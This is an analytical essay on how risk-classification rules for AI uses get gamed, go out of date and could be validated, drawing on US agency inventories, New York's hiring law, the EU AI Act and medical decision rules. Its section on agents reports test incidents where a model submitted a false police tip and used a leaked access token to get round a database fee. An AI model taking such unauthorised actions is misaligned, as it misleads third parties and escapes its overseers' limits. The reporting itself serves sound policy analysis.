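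Starr could be right that some agencies were too cautious, but the argument depends on officials having time to review the AI's work. In October 2026 an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If staff numbers fall, a use can become high-impact even though the description in its entry stays the same.

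### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum safeguards in place for their high-impact uses or stop using them. Some reclassified uses or moved them to a different stage around that time. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that the Environmental Protection Agency moved a records management system out of the high-impact class. The Energy Department did the same with its only two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The State Department retired one use it had listed as a pilot.

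Agencies only have to report safeguards for high-impact AI uses that are fully deployed, under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). Homeland Security had said that a tool that captures and analyses licence plates went into operation in September 2025, but in July it moved the tool back to the pilot stage without giving a reason. It also deleted the safeguard fields, all of which had read "in progress" (FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026)).

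In the same update, the department decided that an identity check for travellers was not high-impact after all. It published no justification and deleted safeguard entries that it had already filled in. It also retired the "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated how likely immigrants were to abscond, and reclassified one airport security tool as high-impact.

Retiring a use isn't gaming the rules if the agency really stops it, because the deadline was meant to end uses that lacked safeguards. The erased entries are harder to explain, because an agency that finds it has classed a harmless tool too strictly has no obvious reason to delete the record of its tests.

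### Innocent explanations

Much of the variation between agencies reflects their work. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, and its high-impact uses include tools that help doctors read breast scans. HHS mostly funds, regulates and studies health care. Excluding Veterans Affairs, the government's high-impact share falls from 12 to 7 per cent. At that rate, HHS would still have about 32 high-impact uses.

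The share of government AI uses classed as high-impact fell from 16.5 per cent in 2024 to 12.3 per cent in 2025, partly because NASA went from reporting 18 uses to 425. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be 13.9 per cent. NASA told FedScoop that most of its AI was still in research (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

Some changes probably did correct mistakes. Copilot is a general office assistant, so Oak Ridge had no obvious reason to class it as high-impact unless staff there used it for something unusual.

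Some inconsistent classifications may be noise rather than evasion. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that two units of Homeland Security treated the same situation in opposite ways. Immigration and Customs Enforcement did not count a use as high-impact if its output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection called such uses high-impact and added that the output was not the sole basis. Two offices at the Justice Department gave different labels to what seems to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, though neither office gained much by disagreeing with the other.

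Noise should push labels in both directions, however. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 175 kept a risk label, 32 lost one and 8 gained one. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would turn up about once in 5,500 times. That overstates the evidence, because the changes were not independent. Nine of the downgrades, for example, were law enforcement uses at Justice. The definition of a risky use also changed between administrations, from uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes to those that are a principal basis for them, so an official applying the new wording honestly could drop a label. Agencies cited the principal basis test for more than half of the downgrades.

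Brookings matched uses by agency and name, so its count leaves out any use that an agency renamed, such as the refugee office's tool. An agency that reworded a use's description would often have reworded its title too, so the 32 downgrades may not include the cases that look most like gaming the rules.

### New York's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent audit for bias, publish the results and notify candidates. The requirement applies if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" a person's decision. The rules that accompany City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or letting it overrule other conclusions. The law therefore does not cover an employer who gives the AI score 30 per cent of the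 weight and an interview 40 per cent, though the score may settle most close cases.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that a search of 391 employers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may be breaking the law, may not use automated hiring tools, or may have decided that the law doesn't apply because a person makes the decision. Outsiders can't tell which, so the low count is stronger evidence that the law is hard to enforce than that employers are evading it.

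In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller concluded that the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law was "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies (*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*). The city received only two complaints in two years, but candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool if nobody has told them about it.

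### Exemptions in Europe

There is much less evidence about the exemptions in Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites the legal scholar Sandra Wachter on how industry lobbying made these exemptions broad, and another scholar, Martin Ebers, on how providers largely certify themselves. Both criticise how legislators wrote the law, and neither criticism shows how vendors use it.

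Nobody seems to have published a count of the vendors that claim an exemption. Vendors have had little to gain from claiming one so far, because the duties for listed uses don't start until December 2027. After that, the EU database in which these vendors must register should show how many claims there are and which exemptions they rely on. If most recruitment tools are registered as "preparatory", those claims would deserve a closer look.

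### When misdescribing pays

An organisation that cares only about cost will misdescribe a use when

*C > p × F*

where *C* is the cost of complying, *p* is the chance that someone catches the misdescription, and *F* is the penalty if they do.

Suppose a New York employer would pay $20,000 for an audit. Fines can reach $1,500 a day for each violation, so 100 days without publishing an audit could cost $150,000. If the city catches one violation in 17, as its review of the 32 companies suggests, the expected fine is about $8,800, which is less than the price of the audit. The chance of being caught would have to exceed 13 per cent for the audit to be cheaper, or 12 per cent if the employer also had to pay for the audit after being caught. The real chance is lower than one in 17, because that figure applies only to companies the city has already chosen to review.

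The audit fee may be the smaller part of the cost of complying. An audit that reveals bias could also lead to a lawsuit, and researchers quoted in Consumer Reports' *New Research* suspect that lawyers sometimes advise companies that breaking the law is less risky than publishing evidence of bias. Most of the audits the researchers found were favourable. Employers with the most biased tools have the strongest reason not to publish, so the law may mainly produce reports on tools with little bias.

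For federal agencies *F* is close to zero, since OMB doesn't fine them and the worst that usually happens is a critical report or news story. Agencies still kept the high-impact label on 175 of the 207 matched uses that had one, although the inequality alone implies that they would label almost nothing high-impact. Many officials evidently follow the rule because it is the rule, or because they want the safeguards. The inequality therefore predicts where officials will be tempted to avoid the label better than it predicts how many will do so.

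It also helps to explain why organisations exploit vague terms. Even an auditor who reads the file closely would struggle to prove that an output was a principal basis for a decision, so *p* is small. A false statement that a tool handles no personal data is much easier to expose.

### Is a committee harder to game?

Case-by-case judgment gives some protection against these tactics. A committee can ask the foundation's staff how long readers spend on an essay, and it can notice that two proposals on the agenda are halves of one tool. Proposers also don't know in advance which wording will affect the decision, whereas with a published threshold they know exactly how much they need to change.

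But proposers can also game a committee. They can choose what to mention, bring a persuasive vendor, wait until the sceptical member is on leave, or learn over several meetings which phrases reassure people. The German officials who trimmed their projects before showing them to the units that could veto them were responding to case-by-case review. By their accounts, the trimming made the projects too cautious, which is also a problem.

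Committees also leave less evidence than rules do. Reporters noticed the change in the refugee office's description only because HHS had answered the same kind of question two years running and published both answers. If a committee had simply approved the project in 2024 and again in 2025, reporters would have had nothing to compare. No study seems to have measured how often people game committees and rules that handle the same kind of case, so on the present evidence committees are only plausibly harder to game, though they are certainly harder to audit.

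A rule can borrow the committee's advantage if someone who doesn't want the tool asks follow-up questions about a sample of the answers.

### Publishing reasons

OMB already makes agencies publish justifications, but these have been disappointing. HHS gave almost the same explanation for two different refugee tools, and Anex-Ries complained that the public gets only two sentences. Publishing reasons can even make gaming the rules easier, because other agencies can see which phrase worked.

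A reason is more useful if it includes a claim that could turn out to be false. For the essay scorer, the foundation could publish how often readers' marks differed from the AI's by more than two points in the last 300 essays, and how long readers spent on each essay. If they almost never differ and take ninety seconds, it is hard to argue that the score is not a principal basis. Agreement alone is weak evidence, because a careful reader should often agree with a good tool.

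Agencies should keep the old entry when they change a label, and give every use a permanent number. Several agencies, including HHS, published no such numbers in 2025, so Brookings had to match uses by name.

### Re-scoring a sample

Independent re-scoring raises *p* directly, but auditors also need to check contracts and budgets, because re-scoring only the uses an agency has listed misses those it left out. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses, but its inspector general found that the agency's inventory omitted a pilot that used Palantir's software to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general believed the pilot was high-impact. Managers said it was not, "even though the model would be potentially flagging loans as fraudulent", according to the inspector general's report, quoted in FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

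The work is feasible. If one re-score takes 15 hours, re-scoring all 110 uses that agencies presumed high-impact and then ruled out would take 1,650 hours, about one person's working year. The agencies reported another 3,056 uses with neither label, and re-scoring a random 5 per cent of those would take about 2,300 hours. Auditors need to check both groups, because checking only the first would give agencies a reason not to presume anything high-impact and would miss HHS's scholarship tool.

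If re-scorers detect half of all misdescriptions, checking every use in the first group makes the chance of being caught, *p*, 50 per cent. Any penalty more than twice the cost of complying then makes misdescribing a use more expensive, on average, than complying. In the second group *p* is only 2.5 per cent, so the penalty would have to be more than 40 times the cost of complying.

Careful people often classify the same use differently, so a single disagreement shouldn't lead to punishment, but the direction of many disagreements is informative. If re-scorers find that an agency was too strict about as often as it was too lenient, its process is noisy and it needs clearer questions. If nearly all the errors are lenient, someone should check who benefits from them. The re-scorers must also be competent and independent of the agency. In New York, one review found one problem and another found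 17.

### Treating unknown answers as risky

Canada's questionnaire gives an unknown answer the fewest points, so a team has no reason to find out the real one. Giving it the most points would give the team a reason to find out. A team that wanted a low score would also have to make a claim such as "the vendor used no personal data", which an auditor could later check, whereas "unknown" is hard to disprove.

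OMB tells agencies that are unsure whether to report an AI use to list it, but it has no similarly cautious default for safeguards. According to Brookings, more than 85 per cent of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information in 2025. If OMB treated a blank field as a missing safeguard, agencies would have to fill it in, obtain a waiver or stop using the tool.

Cautious defaults also send harmless projects to full review, especially early ones whose teams don't know the answers yet. The foundation could give such projects a deadline for replacing each "unknown" and let them continue with test data until then.

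Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, suggests asking whether an AI output is part of the decision-making process instead of whether it is a principal basis for the decision, which "can be really hard to tell". Her question is much easier to answer and would leave less room for gaming, but it would also cover many search and translation tools that do little harm. That would be tolerable if the duties for those tools were light. Making compliance cheaper reduces *C* for every organisation, including those that are never audited.

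## What happens when AI can do something the rule did not foresee?

A rule can also go wrong when everyone answers its questions honestly, because AI has changed since someone wrote them. Suppose the foundation's questionnaire dates from 2023. By 2026 the vendor has added a feature that emails applicants for missing documents, which the questionnaire doesn't cover. Applications have tripled, so the person who "reads each essay independently" now spends thirty seconds on each one, and the answer that keeps the tool under four points means much less. Then the vendor replaces the tool's language model, and the foundation's approval covers software that nobody there has tried.

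The rule does not cover the emails. It uses the presence of a human reader as a proxy for risk, which no longer works. It also still gives the same verdict even though the system has changed.

### A law built around purposes

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when most AI products did one job. Legislators were still negotiating when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and they had to fit general-purpose models into a draft that sorted systems by purpose. In a late version, preserved in Algolia's *Article 52a*, the article on the most powerful models has a letter after its number, presumably because the drafters inserted it between two existing articles. It is now Article 51.

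The Act classifies AI by its purpose, and a general assistant has as many purposes as its users can think of. One clerk at the foundation asks it to translate the newsletter, which is minimal-risk. Another has it answer applicants' questions on the website, which brings a duty to tell them that they are dealing with AI. A third pastes in forty CVs and asks whom to interview for a job, which is a high-risk use. Classifying the assistant as minimal-risk would leave the CV screening unexamined, while classifying it as high-risk would attach testing and documentation duties to translating a newsletter.

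According to the European Commission, a provider must decide a product's intended purpose before the product goes on sale, whether or not anyone uses it that way. The provider of an assistant therefore has to classify uses it has not seen, and the classification depends more on the provider's terms and advertising than on what the assistant does. Employees of one large company had trouble classifying even products with much more clearly defined purposes.

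The legislators responded with a second set of rules for the model itself, whatever people do with it. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many other products. Every provider of such a model must document it, and providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers and reduce them. Because these rules deal with dangers that come from the model itself, they don't help the foundation decide about the third clerk's CVs.

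American agencies classify each use themselves, so they can give the newsletter and the CVs different labels. But an agency that gives an assistant to all its staff may list it once, with a single label for thousands of tasks. Oak Ridge, which put Copilot in the high-impact class and then took it out, may have had this problem. The problem is probably becoming more common. The number of generative AI uses GAO counted at 11 agencies rose from 32 to 282 in a year, and officials at four agencies said the speed of change made it harder to write policies.

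### Actions nobody asked about

An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps and chooses which pages to open, which programs to run and which forms to fill in. Rules for AI use are mostly designed for software that gives a person an answer. The EU flowchart depends on what a system is for, and the American test depends on how much weight its output has in a decision, but neither includes a question about what the system might do while it works.

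Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what can happen as a result. In one test, the company had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July 2026, the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted a tip for the police through the page's form, falsely implying that it might have seen the person they were looking for. The site's filter marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, as they confirmed in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic discovered the incident more than two months later.

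Anthropic had given Claude a list of forbidden actions, including logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but the list did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Similarly, after an incident in its own tests, the UK's AI Security Institute said it had not instructed the models to avoid the internet (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

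Suppose Anthropic had put its test through the foundation's questionnaire. The test doesn't affect who receives money, and it handles no personal information about minors. No person reads each item independently, so the test would get two points, below the four that trigger a full review. All the answers would be true, but they would not have revealed the only thing that went wrong.

A longer list of forbidden actions would only partly help. In another of Anthropic's cases, a model took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Anthropic calls this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Outsiders can't tell how common it is because, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, Anthropic did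 not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, and the cases come from tests and internal use, not from products that an organisation had approved.

An approval form could cover the actions a tool may take. Kok Tin Gan, a security specialist quoted in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, thinks the question is increasingly what authority agents have and which of their actions need approval. The foundation could list what a tool may do, such as reading web pages and saving files in one folder, and have the software block everything else until a person agrees. That would have stopped the false tip even if nobody had thought of murder inquiries. The drawback is that the agent would keep stopping to ask for permission.

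The European Commission's draft treats several linked agents as one system if together they serve an intended high-risk purpose, so a vendor can't avoid the high-risk class by splitting a recruitment tool into harmless-looking parts. But no one intended the Philadelphia tip, so a test of intended purpose would not have caught it.

### When the stand-in wears out

Rule-makers often can't measure risk, so they measure something that usually goes with it. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). Training compute is a useful stand-in because a developer can estimate it before training starts, an inspector can check it against hardware records, and in 2023 the models trained with the most compute were generally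 the most capable.

Crossing the threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. A provider can contest this by showing that its model's capabilities pose no such risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

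The usual estimate of training compute is

*operations = 6 × parameters × tokens*

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Running the model on a token takes about two operations per parameter, and adjusting it afterwards takes about four. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, which makes 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold.

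The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the threshold and about a twelfth of Llama's total, but DeepSeek reported better results than Llama's on most of the tests it published.

The computing power a model uses while answering has also weakened the link between training compute and capability. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that its o1 model solved 74 per cent of the problems in a hard American mathematics exam when it tried each one once. It solved 83 per cent with the consensus of 64 attempts, and 93 per cent when a scoring program chose from 1,000. The training compute was the same in all three cases. The Act counts only the computing that goes into a model before release.

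The threshold also catches more and more models. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. The Act requires the Commission to amend the figure "when necessary" to keep up with better algorithms and hardware, but sets no deadline. The Commission appears not to have amended it since. The old figure was still in place when the Commission's enforcement powers, which include fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

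The law firm Pinsent Masons gives arguments for both raising and lowering the threshold. Raising it would spare the many models that now exceed it, while lowering it would account for cheap training like DeepSeek's. Both arguments are reasonable, but no single threshold can address both. When some models below the threshold are more capable than some above it, the problem is what the rule measures.

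The same thing can happen to the requirement "a person reviews it". A reviewer who needs two minutes to check each action by an agent can check 240 in an eight-hour day. If the agent takes 2,000 actions a day, the reviewer sees 12 per cent of them, and the organisation can still truthfully tick the box. Rules that name a technique also become outdated. The 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI by a list of methods, such as machine learning and statistical approaches. The legislators replaced the list with a description of what AI systems do, which should last longer.

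### Approvals that go out of date

Vendors can change a system without changing its name. In March 2023 and again in June, Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked GPT-4 whether each number in a set was prime. Its accuracy fell from 84 to 51 per cent, partly because the newer version was less likely to reason step by step when asked. Both versions are long obsolete, but organisations still rent AI services that suppliers can update.

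A tool that stays the same can become less accurate if the cases change. For example, the logistic EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying after heart surgery from facts such as the patient's age and the type of operation. Researchers fitted its weights to operations from 1995. Hickey and colleagues (2013) checked it against 317,292 operations in England and Wales between 2001 and 2011.

| | Start of the period | End of the period |
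|---|---|---|
| Average age | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Operations that were only a coronary bypass | 67.5% | 51.2% |
| Deaths the score predicted | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Deaths that occurred | 4.1% | 2.8% |

Patients became older and their operations more complicated, so the score predicted more deaths. Meanwhile surgery and aftercare improved, and fewer patients died. The score predicted about 1.4 deaths for each actual death at the start, and 2.7 at the end. A hospital where 5 per cent of patients died in 2011 would have looked better than expected, although its death rate was nearly twice the average.

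The score could still rank patients by risk, with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, but its predictions had become too high. That is easy to correct by scaling them down. The EU's compute threshold has the more serious problem of no longer ranking reliably. If a questionnaire for AI uses still ranks riskier uses above safer ones, moving the cut-off may be enough to fix it. Otherwise, it needs different questions.

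The foundation's essay tool is subject to both kinds of change. Applicants who write with a chatbot's help in 2026 produce different essays from those the vendor tested the tool on, much as surgeons in 2011 operated on different patients. Levy and Perl note that the EU, American and Chinese frameworks all rest on the assumption that someone can assess a system's risk before deployment. They cite an experiment in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time after trivial changes in wording. An assessment can therefore be unreliable even on the day an organisation makes it.

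### Do people adapt better?

People seem to have an advantage over rules here, but only if they know what the tool can do, and the evidence suggests that even experts often don't. Anyone at the foundation who knows that a tool emails applicants can see that it needs a second look, just as anyone who knows that a man has a broken leg can see that he won't go to the cinema.

Around the start of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records when AI would match a team of top virologists at solving practical laboratory problems. Most said it would happen after 2030. Tests of OpenAI's o3, which came out in April 2025, showed that AI had already reached that level. The median specialist had estimated that such an AI would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3 to 1.5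 per cent.

Experts can overestimate AI as well. In 2025 the research group METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The tools are much better now, so the slowdown may well have gone. The programmers' mistake about it is more worrying for committees, because they still made it after weeks of first-hand experience.

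Similar surprises were reported in 2026, though these are single cases, not controlled comparisons. In June, the software developer Simon Willison described asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find the cause of a stray scrollbar and then leaving the room. Willison returned to find that the model had opened a browser and gone to the right part of the page without being told to use browser tools. Willison had been fairly sure that it could not operate a window at all (*Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, 2026). If a committee had asked whether the model could do this, an experienced user would have said no. By August, Axios was reporting that models' hacking abilities had caught top researchers off guard.

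AI developers don't claim to know in advance what their models will be able to do. Anthropic says it tests models before release because it doesn't yet know their capabilities. A committee member who last tried a chatbot in 2023 is in a far weaker position to judge, and may not realise it.

None of this favours rules, because the people who misjudge AI also write the rules. But people correct their judgments faster than they change rules once they have seen what AI can do. Willison learned in a few minutes what the model could do, whereas the EU's threshold has stayed the same since 2023 despite two years of evidence against it. People have this advantage only if they look at what the AI does. If the foundation's five committee members each spent half an hour trying the current version of a tool before they voted, they would use two and a half hours between them and probably learn more than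 they would from another hour of discussion.

### Repairing a rule before it fails

The easiest fix is to add a "none of these fits" branch that refers the case to people. But somebody has to notice that nothing fits, and a person describing an emailing tool on the foundation's form will find an answer to every question. It would work better to ask about the tool: "Can it do anything besides return text to the person who asked?" A yes would trigger a review, so the essay scorer would be reviewed as soon as it could send emails. Every assistant that can add a calendar entry would also be reviewed, so the foundation would need a list of harmless actions that it could extend with experience.

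An expiry date doesn't depend on anyone noticing anything. Suppose a full review takes 15 hours, a tool changes in some way that matters once every 20 months on average, and each month that such a change goes unreviewed does damage worth 10 hours of work. If the foundation reviews the tool every *T* months, a change waits *T*/2 months on average, so the monthly cost is

*15 ÷ T + (1/20) × 10 × T/2*

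The combined burden of reviews and outdated rules is lowest when the time between reviews, *T*, is √60, or about 7.7 months. If tools change twice as fast, the best interval falls only to 5.5 months, because reviews take time too. Nobody has measured how fast tools change or how much damage outdated rules do, but the formula shows why one expiry date for every tool makes little sense, since a chatbot that gives opening hours could go years between reviews.

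Deadlines also force rule-makers to act. US agencies redo their inventories of AI uses at least once a year, as required, whereas the European Commission, which may amend its compute threshold whenever it thinks this necessary, has not done so. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that when legislators reopened the AI Act in 2026, they mainly delayed its requirements, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo objects that the Act demands too much, but critics who want it stricter could make the same point about delay.

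A new model version is a more precise trigger for review than a date. Canada's directive on automated decisions requires departments to update their questionnaire when a system's functionality or scope changes. In the EU, the provider of a high-risk system must repeat the formal assessment after a "substantial modification". This requirement doesn't cover a system that started out low-risk unless the change gives it a high-risk purpose.

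Version triggers quickly create a lot of work. Suppose 25 of the foundation's tools run on one company's model, which gets four new versions a year. That makes 100 reviews, or 1,500 hours if all of them are full reviews. Regulators have the same problem on a larger scale. The EU unit that evaluates AI models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If 30 models each had four new versions a year, the unit would have less than four months of one person's time for each version, even if it did nothing else.

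Automatic retesting is much cheaper. The foundation could keep 300 old essays with marks that a panel agreed on, and run every new version on them. If the old version missed the panel's mark by more than two points on 12 essays and the new one does so on 27, someone should investigate, because chance would rarely produce that gap. Levy and Perl propose a stricter version, in which an authority first fixes an acceptable failure rate and anyone can then retest the system against it, though they concede that the statistical assumption behind their method doesn't hold everywhere. Such tests can show that a system has become worse at its old task, but they don't detect new abilities. A new version could mark all 300 essays as well as before and also follow an instruction, hidden in an essay, to award full marks.

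Organisations can also publish the cases they have decided, so that people can compare new proposals with real examples. Employees who tried the EU classification tool liked worked examples far more than links to the law. Adding cases updates the guidance without anyone rewriting the rule, and the list records what people thought at the time. But an old decision can mislead if it relied on a limit that AI no longer has. The foundation might have approved its newsletter translator in 2024 because it "only translates", and staff could cite that decision for years after the vendor added a button that sends the newsletter to 9,000 people.

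Each entry should therefore state what the tool could do on the day of the decision. If the translator's entry reads "returns text to one member of staff and cannot send anything", anyone who sees the new button will know that the old decision does not cover it.

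## How could a rule for AI use be validated?

Expiry dates and test cases keep a good rule up to date, but they can't fix a bad one. To find out whether its rule is good, an organisation must validate it by comparing the rule's verdicts with a reference standard on cases that weren't used to write it. Medical researchers have done this for decades with short rules much like the foundation's questionnaire. They also check whether patients do better once doctors start using a rule.

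### How doctors tested a rule for injured ankles

Only about 15 per cent of people who come to an emergency department with an injured ankle have a significant fracture, but doctors used to X-ray nearly all of them. In the early 1990s Ian Stiell and other researchers in Ottawa developed the Ottawa ankle rules to help doctors identify which patients could safely go home without an X-ray.

The first step was derivation, which means building the rule from data. In *A study to develop clinical decision rules for the use of radiography* (1992), doctors at two hospitals recorded 32 facts about each of 750 injured adults before the X-ray. The researchers checked how consistently doctors judged each fact and how strongly it was associated with a fracture, then searched for the combination that best separated patients with fractures from those without. For patients with pain near the bony knobs on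 either side of the ankle, the rule called for an X-ray if they were 55 or older, if the back edge or tip of either knob was tender, or if they could not put weight on the foot just after the injury and still could not in the emergency department. The rule identified all 70 significant ankle fractures, and following it would have reduced ankle X-rays by 36 per cent.

A decision rule nearly always performs well on the patients used to develop it. *Decision rules for the use of radiography in acute ankle injuries* (1993) therefore reports a test on 1,032 new patients, in whom the rule detected all 121 ankle fractures and a companion rule for the middle of the foot detected 48 of 49 fractures. The researchers then used these patients' data to refine both rules, so they needed new patients to test the refined versions. Among another 453 people, the refined rules detected all 50 ankle fractures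 and all 19 foot fractures. With only 50 ankle fractures in that test, the refined ankle rule could still miss up to 7 per cent of ankle fractures in general.

Doctors did not always interpret the rules the same way. Their agreement on the ankle rule, measured for 116 patients, had a kappa of only 0.56. A rule can evidently work despite that much disagreement, presumably because doctors seldom disagree about patients who have a fracture.

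The rules also had to work in other places. *Validation of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Iran* (Yazdani, Jahandideh and Ghofrani, 2006) tested them on 200 patients. They picked up all 37 fractures and correctly cleared 40.5 per cent of patients without one, almost the same share as in the original Ottawa data. *Accuracy of Ottawa ankle rules to exclude fractures of the ankle* (2003) pooled 27 studies of 15,581 patients. It estimated that if 15 per cent of patients have a fracture, fewer than 1.4 per cent of those the rules clear will have one. Thirty years after the rules were derived, *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures* (Gomes, Chau and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the evidence for adults again.

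An accurate rule has no effect if doctors ignore it. *Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* (1994) compared a hospital that adopted the rules with one that didn't. Ankle X-rays fell by 28 per cent at the hospital that adopted them and rose by 2 per cent at the other. Patients without a fracture who went home without an X-ray spent 80 minutes in the department, compared with 116 minutes for those who had one.

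Stiell, Wells and colleagues (1995), in *Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules for use of radiography*, then introduced the rules at eight hospitals. More than 200 doctors got a one-hour lecture, pocket cards and posters, but could still order any X-ray. Among 12,777 patients, the share who had an ankle X-ray fell from 82.8 per cent in the year before to 60.9 per cent in the year after.

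The researchers phoned the patients without a known fracture who had gone home without an X-ray. Doctors had missed a fracture in 7 of 1,301, and they had applied the rules correctly in only one of those cases. The rate of missed fractures was about the same among patients who did have an X-ray. Doctors also found six fractures that the rules would have missed. They had overridden the rules in these cases, mostly because the ankle was badly swollen, which the rules don't cover. These are examples of Meehl's broken-leg case, in which a person knows a relevant fact that the rule leaves out.

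None of these trials assigned hospitals at random, but Auleley, Ravaud and colleagues did so with five Paris hospitals in *Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules in France* (1997). Doctors requested X-rays for 78.9 per cent of patients at the hospitals using the rules and 99 per cent at the others. Over the next five months, with only posters as a reminder, the share at the hospitals using the rules rose to 83.1 per cent, still well below the 98 per cent before the trial.

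### A checklist that worked in eight hospitals

Stiell and colleagues wrote in 1995 that very few decision rules had been shown to change what doctors do. The surgical safety checklist shows why it is worth testing whether a rule changes practice. Between 2007 and 2008, eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania introduced a 19-item list meant to improve communication in the operating theatre. According to *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009), the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and the complication rate from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent. There were just under 4,000 patients in each period, so deaths fell from roughly 56 to 32. Britain's health service began a nationwide programme within weeks of the paper's publication.

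A larger test soon followed in Ontario, which began requiring hospitals in July 2010 to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the months before and after each hospital adopted one. Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, changes that chance could easily explain. An effect as large as the one in the eight hospitals would have cut deaths to about 0.38 per cent. The data are still consistent with a smaller benefit, of up to about a fifth fewer deaths.

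Urbach and colleagues offer two kinds of explanation. One is that Ontario's surgeons may not really have used the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98 per cent of operations after the first few months, but the province required no team training, and a Dutch hospital that made the checklist compulsory completed it in full for only 39 per cent of operations. The other is that the original gain may have been smaller than it appeared. The eight hospitals knew that researchers were watching, and without comparison hospitals, any other improvement in the same months would have looked like an effect of the checklist.

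Both explanations matter for AI rules. A questionnaire that works well in one enthusiastic department may have no effect in a hundred departments that are required to use it, and completed forms are evidence only that people filled them in.

### The same stages for an AI rule

Each stage has a counterpart for decisions about AI uses.

| Stage | Ottawa ankle rules | Rule for AI uses |
|---|---|---|
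| Derivation | Record 32 facts about each patient before the X-ray | Answer many candidate questions about past proposals without knowing how they turned out |
| Validation | Apply the finished rule to new patients | Freeze the questionnaire and apply it to next year's proposals |
| Testing elsewhere | Repeat the test in other hospitals and countries | Repeat the test in an organisation with different staff and tools |
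| Trial of use | Compare hospitals that adopt the rule with others | Compare departments that adopt the rule with others |

The EU, Canadian and American instruments went into use without any published work on the earlier stages. Derivation would be the hardest stage to add afterwards. The Ottawa researchers had 70 fractures to learn from. If one approved AI use in 200 causes serious harm, collecting 70 harmful ones would take 14,000 approvals, nearly four times the number of uses that all US federal agencies reported for 2025. It would be more practical for the rule to predict whether a full review finds something that the team has to change. If that happens in one review out of five, 350 reviews would yield 70 examples.

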